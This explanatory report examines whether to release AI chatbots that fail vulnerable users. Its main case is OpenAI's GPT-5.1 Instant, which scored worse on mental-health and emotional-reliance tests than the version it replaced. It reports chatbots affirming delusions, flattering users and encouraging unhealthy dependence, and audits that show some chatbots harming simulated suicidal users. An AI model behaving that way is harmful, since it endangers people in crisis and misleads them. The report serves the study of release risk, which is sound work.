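# Deciding whether to release an AI system known to fail a small, vulnerable group

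## The decision and its terms

Tests before release sometimes show that a new AI system serves most people better than the old one but fails a few people badly, such as users in a mental health crisis, children, or people with a rare medical condition. The developer then has to decide whether to release it anyway, and in what form, with a fair idea of who will be harmed. Makers of medicines, medical devices and cars face similar decisions. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, made such a decision in November 2025 and published enough about the release for outsiders to follow most of the reasoning.

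### The release of GPT-5.1 Instant

On November 12, 2025, OpenAI began making a new model, GPT-5.1 Instant, the default in ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million users. The same day, it published a system card, a public document that reports a model's tests and known limits. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) included results from two tests OpenAI had introduced a month earlier. The mental health test uses conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance test looks for responses that encourage an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. In both tests, a language model grades the responses, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's policies.

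| Share of responses within policy | GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | GPT-5 Instant, October 3 | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |

The new model did far better than the August version but somewhat worse than the October version, which it was about to replace. OpenAI called the drops on both tests "slight", but they look larger as failure rates. From the October version to the new model, the share of bad responses about doubled on the mental health test, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and about quadrupled on the emotional reliance test, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

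OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models had handled badly, mostly very long conversations that already contained bad responses from earlier models, so neither pair of numbers describes ordinary use. The scores also differ between documents. The August version scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and 0.688 in the November card, published sixteen days later. OpenAI had warned that the tests might change, so only comparisons within a single table mean much.

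OpenAI also had a little evidence from real use. It had run A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one, and measured how often each model gave undesired responses. Compared with the October version, GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better on mental health, worse on emotional reliance, and about the same on suicide and self-harm, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in all of these results. The hard test had shown the new model doing worse on both mental health and emotional reliance. The live measurements matched it only on emotional reliance, which probably makes that the more worrying of the two results.

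OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), explained the release by saying that users wanted an AI that was "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart. It said the new model was "warmer by default", followed instructions more closely and did better in mathematics and coding. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, added that it scored higher on factual accuracy. She wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships or well-being was "extremely rare", but that such cases "matter deeply". Reports of such cases were already public, and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) covered the launch alongside accounts from users and their families of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

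OpenAI promised to keep measuring after launch, to improve how the models handle emotional reliance, and to add safeguards where the measurements showed a need, such as sending sensitive conversations to a safer model. Simo promised continued work with clinicians and a new council of experts on well-being. Neither gave a date or a number for any of these promises.

Outside readers complained about how little the card disclosed. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that it gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted the regression in *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* and called the short card disappointing, if understandable for a small upgrade. The complaint is fair, because OpenAI did not state how many conversations each test used or give a margin of error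 for the scores, so a reader cannot tell how much of the drop might be noise. Mowshowitz later objected in *GPT 5.5*, a review of another OpenAI card, that such scores measure only whether the model broke policy, so a response can pass without helping a fragile person.

The model's later history is mixed. A month after the launch, its successor GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 on mental health but only 0.938 on emotional reliance, still below October's level, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI then built a harder test, in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.832 on mental health in this test and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 1.000. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, four months after the launch, though developers could still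 build on it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant although it did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. The company faced the same kind of decision in August 2026, when it released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that this version scored 0.901 on self-harm in simulated conversations, a statistically significant drop from the previous model's 0.967. It also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors. In both cases, OpenAI had seen no increase in bad responses during live experiments, and it committed to finding out why the two kinds of test gave different results.

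### The parts of the decision

A *failure mode* is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong, such as affirming a user's delusions. Unlike a stray mistake, it is something the developer can expect to happen again after release. Someone has to define what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes written guides to ideal and undesired behavior, with outside experts reviewing the definitions. Every score in the table above depends on how those guides separate the two.

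The *vulnerable group* consists of people who are more likely than others to encounter the failure or to be badly harmed by it. Some belong to it permanently, for instance because of a disability, and others for a few weeks, during a manic episode or after a bereavement. *Prevalence* is the share of users who are in the group in a given period, and it depends heavily on how the group is defined. OpenAI counted 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, while mental health professionals interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) pointed to the 5% to 15% of the population who may be prone to delusional thinking. The *failure rate* is the share of relevant conversations or events in which the system goes wrong.

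Whether a failure rate is good or bad depends on the *baseline* the new system is compared with, which could be the previous version, another product, human help, or no help. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two baselines and got opposite results. Since people were using the October version when GPT-5.1 Instant launched, it is the better baseline for judging what the release changed.

A developer weighs the harm against the *aggregate benefit*, which is the total gain, or total fall in harm, across everyone affected. For GPT-5.1 Instant, this included safety gains as well as a more pleasant tone. The share of responses that stayed within policy when users tried known tricks for getting around the rules rose from 0.850 to 0.976, and the scores for hateful and harassing content also improved. *Concentrated harm* is harm that falls mostly on one identifiable kind of person. The aggregate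 benefit doesn't show whether harm is concentrated, so the developer needs to record the two separately.

*Safeguards* are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm, such as retraining, routing, age limits and warnings. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once they are all in place, and the developer accepts this risk by releasing the system. Test scores can be a poor guide to residual risk when the tests leave out some safeguards. OpenAI, for example, ran its August 2026 tests on the model without the extra protections it has in ChatGPT.

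Last, someone decides whether to release the model. Simo announced GPT-5.1 and also headed OpenAI's mental health initiative, according to Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*. When one person holds both roles, the person who wants the launch must also hear the objections, but this arrangement provides no independent check. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report from four employees. He wrote that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This does not prove that the goal decided the release of GPT-5.1, but it is a reason to ask who accepted the emotional reliance result and on what grounds. The card names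 nobody. Such facts belong in a *decision record*, the internal document that states the known risk, the reasons for release, who accepted the risk and when it must be reviewed. OpenAI also did not publish a *withdrawal threshold*, a result fixed before release at which it would restrict the model or take it down.

### Rarity and vulnerability

Groups like these are usually both small and vulnerable. The two problems are easy to confuse, but they have different effects and need different remedies.

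When a group is small, harm to it barely changes the overall failure rate. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in the group, and a new model doubles the failure rate in those conversations from 5% to 10%. That adds only 5 failures per 100,000 conversations overall. An A/B test with 100,000 conversations on each side would show about 5 failures in this group with the old model and 10 with the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the wide error bars on its live results for GPT-5.1. A company can also miss rare harm because nobody there is looking for it. Early in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

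The way to deal with rarity is to seek out hard cases, as OpenAI did when it built its two tests. Vulnerability is harder to deal with, partly because the same response does more damage. Most people would laugh at a chatbot that told them they were living in a computer simulation, but ChatGPT told this to an accountant in New York, one of the users Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as losing touch with reality. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT was the cause, but they do show how severe the outcomes were.

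Vulnerability also weakens the signals a company normally uses to learn that a product is bad. Someone who believes a delusion won't see an answer that confirms it as an error, and may well rate that answer highly. In April 2025, users in an A/B test preferred a version of the earlier model GPT-4o and returned to it more often, but OpenAI withdrew that version within days of its release because of its flattery. A joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, among those who used ChatGPT most. The study did not establish whether heavy use caused the poor outcomes or the reverse. Either way, a team that measures satisfaction by return visits will tend to count these people as its most satisfied customers.

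The system may also miss the problem. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots overlooked warning signs scattered through a conversation. It also pointed out that good answers to explicit questions about suicide do not address most mental health concerns.

Leaving is also difficult for those who do notice. OpenAI kept GPT-5 available for three months after the GPT-5.1 launch, but only to paying subscribers. It offered everyone a choice of personalities, which helps users who know what is good for them. Simo acknowledged the weakness of this approach when she wrote that, if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her.

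A group can be small or vulnerable without being both. A voice assistant may misunderstand speakers of an uncommon dialect, but they notice at once and can complain or switch to another product. Children are vulnerable but are not a small group. The developer needs better sampling for a small group, and somebody other than the user to watch for harm to a vulnerable one, because vulnerable users' ratings, complaints and cancellations will arrive late or not at all.

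### Three situations

"The new system is worse for vulnerable users" can describe quite different states of affairs.

In the mildest case, the group gains less than others do. For example, a new version of a medical chatbot might be much better on common diseases but only slightly better on rare ones. Patients with rare diseases could fairly ask why the developer put so little effort into their conditions, but holding back the new version would leave them with a worse chatbot.

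A system sometimes helps a group on average but hurts some of its members. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the slower reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside Instant, comes close to this. Its mental health score rose from 0.466 to 0.684, while its emotional reliance score slipped from 0.812 to 0.785. (Live measurements of emotional reliance showed an improvement, this time with high confidence, so the slip may not have reached real users.) On the test scores, "emotionally vulnerable users" as a whole seem to have gained, although those prone to emotional reliance lost a little. Much therefore depends on whether the developer can tell beforehand who will be hurt. Safeguards can also help some members of a group and hurt others. One reader replied to Simo's post that a friendly ChatGPT had helped them get over psychological abuse, and that OpenAI's recent safety routing "too often got in the way".

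The hardest case is a release that makes the group worse off so that others gain. Compared with October, GPT-5.1 Instant may have done this to people prone to emotional dependence. This would mean that the harm and the gain were causally linked, but OpenAI did not explain in the card why the scores fell. Perhaps the warmth that most users enjoyed also encouraged attachment, in which case OpenAI could not have removed the harm without giving up some of the benefit. Or perhaps the drop was an accident of training that a few more weeks of work would have repaired. The mental health score jumped to 0.995 a month later, which fits the second explanation, at least for that test. The emotional reliance score did not recover in the same way, which fits the first. If a defect is repairable, the developer is choosing between releasing now and releasing later, and the only benefit to weigh against the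 harm is what everyone else would lose by waiting.

Where the conflict is real, no one in the group has a reason of their own to welcome the release, so the benefits to other people alone must justify it. Mowshowitz considered an argument of this form for keeping GPT-4o, that its benefits were diffuse and its harms concentrated, and did not think it worked in practice. The argument is stronger when other people gain a lot, as with a medicine that saves many lives and endangers a few patients, than when they gain only a warmer tone of voice.

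## Estimating how many people will be harmed

A developer that has found a failure mode still has to estimate how much harm it will do. The simplest way is to multiply four numbers:

serious harms per week = weekly users × prevalence × failure rate × chance that a failure causes serious harm

The first two numbers give the size of the vulnerable group in a week. Multiplying that by the failure rate gives the number of failures the group encounters, assuming each person has one relevant conversation a week. The last number should count only harm that would not have happened otherwise. People in a crisis are already at high risk, and some who get a bad reply would have come to harm even after a good one.

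Because the numbers are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the estimate by the same factor. A developer that overestimates prevalence tenfold will overestimate the harm tenfold, even if its other numbers are correct.

### How far OpenAI's figures go

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares into 560,000 and 1.2 million people, which implies 800 million weekly users. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the same shares would come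 to at least 630,000 and 1.35 million people. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change these estimates a lot, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 70 users in every 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 63 true cases and about 100 false ones. The developer would then estimate prevalence at 0.16%, more than twice the true figure of 0.07%. The false alarms would also lower the measured failure rate. If the model gave bad replies to 3% of the users who show these signs and to none of those flagged by mistake, the measured failure rate among flagged users would be only about 1.2%.

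OpenAI published only relative changes in the failure rate in live use. It estimated that its October 2025 update had cut bad responses by 65% for mental health and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But a 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If 560,000 people each received one relevant reply a week, the first would leave 39,200 bad replies a week and the second 3,920. In tests, the updated model complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 mental health conversations. These were deliberately hard cases, so multiplying 560,000 people by the remaining 8% would give a large number that is not a meaningful estimate of failures in live use.

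Experts also disagree about what counts as a failure. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI, and they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. These were difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary replies may well be higher. But even small grading errors matter when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of good replies as bad, a true failure rate of 2% will be measured as about 3%. Two versions of a system can still be compared if the grader makes the same mistakes on both, but an estimate of total harm will be wrong.

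OpenAI did not publish any estimate of the last number, how often a bad response leads to injury. The rate can't be calculated from the nearly 50 crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found either, because nobody knows the total number of bad responses. To estimate it, a company would have to follow users after a bad reply and compare them with similar users who got a good one.

OpenAI has since published some absolute failure rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covers about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, sampled from two weeks in March 2026. For every 100,000 responses, an automated grader found 5.2 that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, 3.7 that gave unsafe help with self-harm, and 32.1 that encouraged unhealthy dependence.

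Dividing these rates by the prevalence figures from October does not give the missing failure rate among vulnerable users. OpenAI had estimated that 0.03% of messages, or 30 in every 100,000, indicated heightened emotional attachment, so 32.1 bad responses per 100,000 would mean an impossible failure rate of 107%. The two sets of figures come from different models and months, and probably use different definitions. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. To get a usable failure rate, a developer has to count failures and relevant conversations in the same sample.

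### An invented example

No real release has all four numbers available, so this example uses invented ones to show how they fit together. A chatbot service has 10 million weekly users. In any given week, 10,000 of them are in a mental health crisis, and each gets one reply relevant to it. An update raises the share of these replies that are bad from 2% to 3%, and 1 in 1,000 bad replies leads to a serious injury. The update also cuts dangerous medical errors among all users from 8,000 to 4,000 a week, and 1 in 10,000 of these errors leads to a serious injury.

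| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies to people in crisis, per week | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Serious injuries from bad replies, per year | 10.4 | 15.6 | +5.2 |
| Dangerous medical errors, per week | 8,000 | 4,000 | −4,000 |
| Serious injuries from medical errors, per year | 41.6 | 20.8 | −20.8 |
| All serious injuries, per year | 52.0 | 36.4 | −15.6 |

The update causes about 5 more serious injuries a year among people in crisis and prevents about 21 caused by medical errors, a net fall of about 16. A developer that looked only at the total would see a 30% improvement.

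For a person in crisis, the update raises the weekly chance of serious injury from a bad reply from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 33,000. For other users, the chance falls from 1 in 12.5 million to 1 in 25 million. The person in crisis therefore goes from about 250 times the weekly risk of other users to about 750 times. This threefold increase somewhat overstates the update's effect on people in crisis, because their own risk rose by half and the rest of the increase comes from other users becoming safer. People in crisis also benefit from the better medical answers, but if they ask medical questions as often as other people do, this prevents about one injury among them every 48 years.

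Weekly figures also don't show how many different people are in crisis over a year, which affects how concentrated the harm is. If the same 10,000 people were in crisis all year, the 15.6 serious injuries would mean a risk of about 1 in 640 for each person. If every crisis lasted a week and never recurred, the same number of injuries would be spread across 520,000 people, a risk of about 1 in 33,000 each.

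The update's harms would equal its benefits if it caused four times as much harm as the developer estimated. This would happen if 1 in 250 bad replies caused a serious injury instead of 1 in 1,000, if 40,000 people were in crisis instead of 10,000, or if both figures were twice as high as the developer thought. A fourfold error is fairly small here. The share of people who may be prone to delusional thinking, 5% or more, is about seventy times the 0.07% of users in whom OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania. A developer should therefore calculate this break-even point along with its best estimate, particularly when the chance of injury is little more than a guess.

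### Why ordinary tests miss the change

Suppose the service tries the update on 100,000 users for a week, with half of them on each version. Only about 100 users will be in crisis, 50 on each version. The developer should expect the old version to give them one bad reply and the new version to give them one or two. In about half of such trials, the new version will give no more bad replies than the old one.

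In the same trial, the old version would make about 40 dangerous medical errors and the new one about 20. That difference has roughly a 70% chance of reaching statistical significance, so the trial will probably detect the benefit, but it will almost certainly miss the harm to people in crisis. A developer could run the trial honestly, see medical errors halve and nothing unusual among people in crisis, and conclude that the update was better for everybody.

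A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed on each side to tell two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 3%, n is about 3,800 crisis conversations on each side. Since one user in 1,000 is in crisis, the trial would need 3.8 million users on each side, or about three-quarters of everyone who uses the service. A trial that large is hardly different from a release. The developer could instead keep the 100,000-user trial running, but that would take about 76 weeks.

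Small tests often find no failures, but this does not show that a system is safe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. A system with no failures in 100 crisis conversations could therefore still have a failure rate of about 3%, the rate of the worse version in the example. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. The conversations would also have to be reasonably independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 variations on ten prompts would not be enough.

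Finding a kind of failure that nobody has thought to look for takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times in their sample. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that 700,000 conversations were enough to catch any that occurred in more than about 2.9 responses per 100,000. The rule of three alone would have given a threshold of 0.4. GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe responses on self-harm in live use, 3.7 per 100,000, is only just above the rate needed for the audit to reveal the problem if OpenAI had not already been looking for it.

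The developer could make up for the shortage of cases by testing on past conversations. The invented service has about 10,000 crisis conversations every week, so both versions could answer the same messages from 3,800 of them offline, and the developer could compare the answers without exposing anybody to the new version. Finding these conversations would require a detector, which would make errors. It may miss distress in the same people the chatbot is most likely to misread, and the comparison would then leave out the worst failures.

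### Forecasting rare failures

OpenAI already does something similar with ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues cut off past conversations after a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and counted the bad ones. They used this count to forecast the failure rate after release, and later checked the forecast against live use with the same grader. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they fixed the final forecasts after the launch but before looking at the live results. The forecasts did poorly on the three kinds of failure that matter most here.

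| Bad responses per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 Thinking, live | GPT-5.4 Thinking, forecast | GPT-5.4 Thinking, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Emotional reliance got about two and a half times worse, although comparing the forecasts with the previous model's live rates would have suggested a slight improvement. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they think they can fix.

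OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across all the models and kinds of misbehavior studied. That is good for events this rare, but an error that size could hide a rise from 2% to 3%. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If each user of the invented service gets ten replies a week, the 300 bad replies after the update are 1 in 333,000. Replaying a random sample of conversations would miss them, so the developer has to seek out crisis conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest something close to this for future versions, which would oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

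OpenAI's older tests, built from hard cases, have been less accurate than the simulation at predicting how live failure rates will change. In 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the older tests predicted the direction of the change 7 times, little better than chance, while the simulation predicted it 12 times. None of the 13 cases concerned mental health or emotional reliance, so this is only indirect evidence about the scores that worried readers of the GPT-5.1 card. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

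It also tests only one response at a time, in a conversation that the old model has shaped, so it cannot show a new model slowly drawing a user into a delusion over fifty replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

Some failures are too rare for any of these methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says plain sampling becomes infeasible for events with probabilities of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. A popular chatbot is used so much that such events still happen regularly, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behavior nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

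In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small tests to large numbers of queries. A model's answers vary between attempts, so even a query that got a safe answer has some probability, p, of getting a harmful one. They estimated p for each test query and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest p in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for help making dangerous chemicals, were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

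An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when a single failure would be a disaster and the developer wants to know whether to expect one, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 2% from 3%. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones. This is easier to achieve with requests about chlorine gas than with the conversation of someone who is becoming manic.

### Audits of real and simulated conversations

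*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model searched each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Two clinical psychologists read the rest and found real risk in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations. The other three involved self-harm, not suicide.

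The chain requires the failure rate among conversations with real risk. Three misses come to 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of those flagged, but both figures are too low because most of the 20,000 conversations, and many of the 800 flagged, contained no risk to miss. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the flagged conversations, which leaves at most 536 with real risk and a failure rate of at least 0.56%. For suicide alone, there were no failures, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.6% if all 536 conversations involved suicide. The true limit is higher because some concerned only self-harm.

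Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, since nobody read the conversations that the language model did not flag. They also raised the number of positive searches needed to send a conversation to the psychologists, from one out of four in the first half of the sample to three in the second half. All three misses came from the first half.

Of the three audits, this one still provides the best evidence about ordinary use, and real users proved hard to imitate. One had invented a code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts, which Ash interpreted correctly and the classifier did not. But the audit defined failure narrowly, as not offering crisis resources to someone at risk. It did not cover delusions or mania, or follow users afterward. In one of the three misses, the user wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after talking to Ash, so a failure by this definition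 does not necessarily cause harm, and providing a hotline number does not guarantee that someone is safe.

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash and several general-purpose models on published tests. The failure rate depended heavily on the questions. GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers 44% of the time on ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, but gave none in 2,000 attempts on another set covering suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

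Simulated patients let researchers study situations that would be unethical to set up with real people. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. They tested each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second model scored the chatbots from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

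The scores, where higher is worse, were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and rose as conversations went on. Mentally healthy simulated users with the same aims got safer responses. This supports the view that the harm is concentrated, and that a test using typical users or single messages will understate it. The chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, GPT-5 averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst.

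To check the automated judge's scores, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at only 0.41. The automated judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but that is a low standard. The psychologists in the Ash audit agreed 97% of the time, probably because they only had to judge whether there was a risk and whether the user got crisis resources.

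Weilnhammer and colleagues' results are better suited to finding where a chatbot fails than to estimating how often. The researchers instructed their simulated users to provoke failures, which real users mostly don't do. They also reached the models through developer interfaces, without the extra safeguards in products such as ChatGPT. They describe their results as a floor on the risk, which is hard to accept as a claim about frequency. Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs one of the authors. It also makes the chatbot Copilot, which was not among the nine tested.

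In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots between May and July 2026 as the public uses them, including any safeguards their makers had added. The researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and FAR.AI, a research organization. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts and the other with an explicit plan. For each person and stage, it held ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbot configurations, for a total of 960. GPT-5.4 then marked harmful behavior by the chatbots, such as validating harmful beliefs or standing in for professional care.

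| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too wide for minor disagreements about grading to explain. The absolute failure rates are less certain. If one harmful mark counts as a failure instead of five, Claude Sonnet 5's rate rises from 10.0% to 46.7% and GPT-5.5's from 16.7% to 48.3%. Six professionals approved the definitions of harmful behavior, but Liao and colleagues do not report that anyone checked the marks GPT-5.4 gave the conversations. The simulated people also spoke and lived like Singaporeans, and chatbots may respond differently to users elsewhere.

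An average over all people in crisis can hide whether a chatbot does better or worse as the crisis becomes more severe. When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to an explicit plan, the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with at least five harmful marks fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok 4.3's rose from 65.0% to 100%. Grok 4.3 recognized the danger in 85% of its conversations and still did badly. A developer that measures only whether its chatbot notices a crisis could therefore count a conversation as a success even when the chatbot's reply makes matters worse.

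## Comparing the new system with what people use now

The update in the invented example raises the share of bad replies from 2% to 3%, which leaves people in crisis worse off than with the old version. If their only alternative were a rival chatbot that failed 10% of the time, a 3% rate would be a large improvement.

### How the baseline can decide the answer

A developer usually has five baselines to choose from, and each answers a different question.

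| Baseline | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The last version | What will this release change for current users? | A bad last version flatters its successor, and a run of small losses never looks serious |
| The best earlier version | Has the developer given up safety it had already achieved? | That version may have been worse in other ways |
| A rival product | What would users get if they switched? | The developer can pick a weak rival |
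| Human help | Does the system do as well as a therapist, doctor or driver? | Many users cannot get that help, and the average person may set a low standard |
| Nothing | Is the group better off with the system than without it? | It is a low bar, and measuring it properly takes a controlled trial |

The card for GPT-5.1 Instant shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. If OpenAI had left out the October column, the remaining numbers would still have been accurate, but readers would have seen only large improvements on mental health and emotional reliance.

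Comparing each release only with the last one also allows a slow decline. If a failure rate rises by a tenth with every release, it will nearly double after seven, although no single increase looks alarming. A developer can catch this by keeping the best earlier score in the table.

A developer has even more choice of baseline when it compares its system with rival products. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations, and measured how often the replies broke a code against flattery, false intimacy and similar behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 broke it in 28.6% of checks, compared with 30.8% for an Opus model from February and 13.8% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5's rate was about half that of the open-weight models. Anthropic could therefore accurately describe its model as an improvement, even though xAI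 could show that it did twice as badly as Grok.

Grok 4.7's lead is also weak evidence of how well it serves any particular group. It still failed 53.1% of the checks on whether a model makes clear that it is an AI when a user treats it as a person. That failure matters a great deal for someone who is starting to believe that a chatbot is alive. The study did not test users with mental illness. When Liao and colleagues simulated suicidal users, the earlier Grok 4.3 was among the worst chatbots they tested.

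Changing the baseline partway through an argument is the least noticeable way to make a release look better than it is. A developer might compare the new version's accuracy with the last version's, because accuracy has improved, but compare its handling of a crisis with having no help at all, because crisis handling has got worse. Changing the population has the same effect, such as when a developer answers a question about children with a figure for all users.

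The best protection against selective comparison is to report results against every plausible baseline, separately for the vulnerable group and for all users. The developer could still emphasize whichever comparison it likes, so it should also state before testing which one it will base the decision on. That baseline should normally be whatever people would use if the system were not released. For an update, this is the current version. For a new product, it may differ between groups. Most users might turn to a competing product, while people who cannot afford a therapist might have nothing.

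### Chatbots and mental illness

Whether mentally ill people benefit from a chatbot depends on the illness, the chatbot and what it is compared with. The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Among those who used it, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about eating and weight by 19%. All three groups improved more than people on the waiting list, by amounts that researchers usually call moderate to large.

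A waiting list is close to the "nothing" baseline. It probably makes the chatbot look slightly better than it is, since people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for other help, but many patients do face a similar wait. A greater limitation is that Heinz and colleagues excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, the users OpenAI's tests mostly cover. Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad answer from Therabot. The trial supports offering a purpose-built chatbot under supervision to people with depression or anxiety, which is quite different from releasing a general chatbot to everyone.

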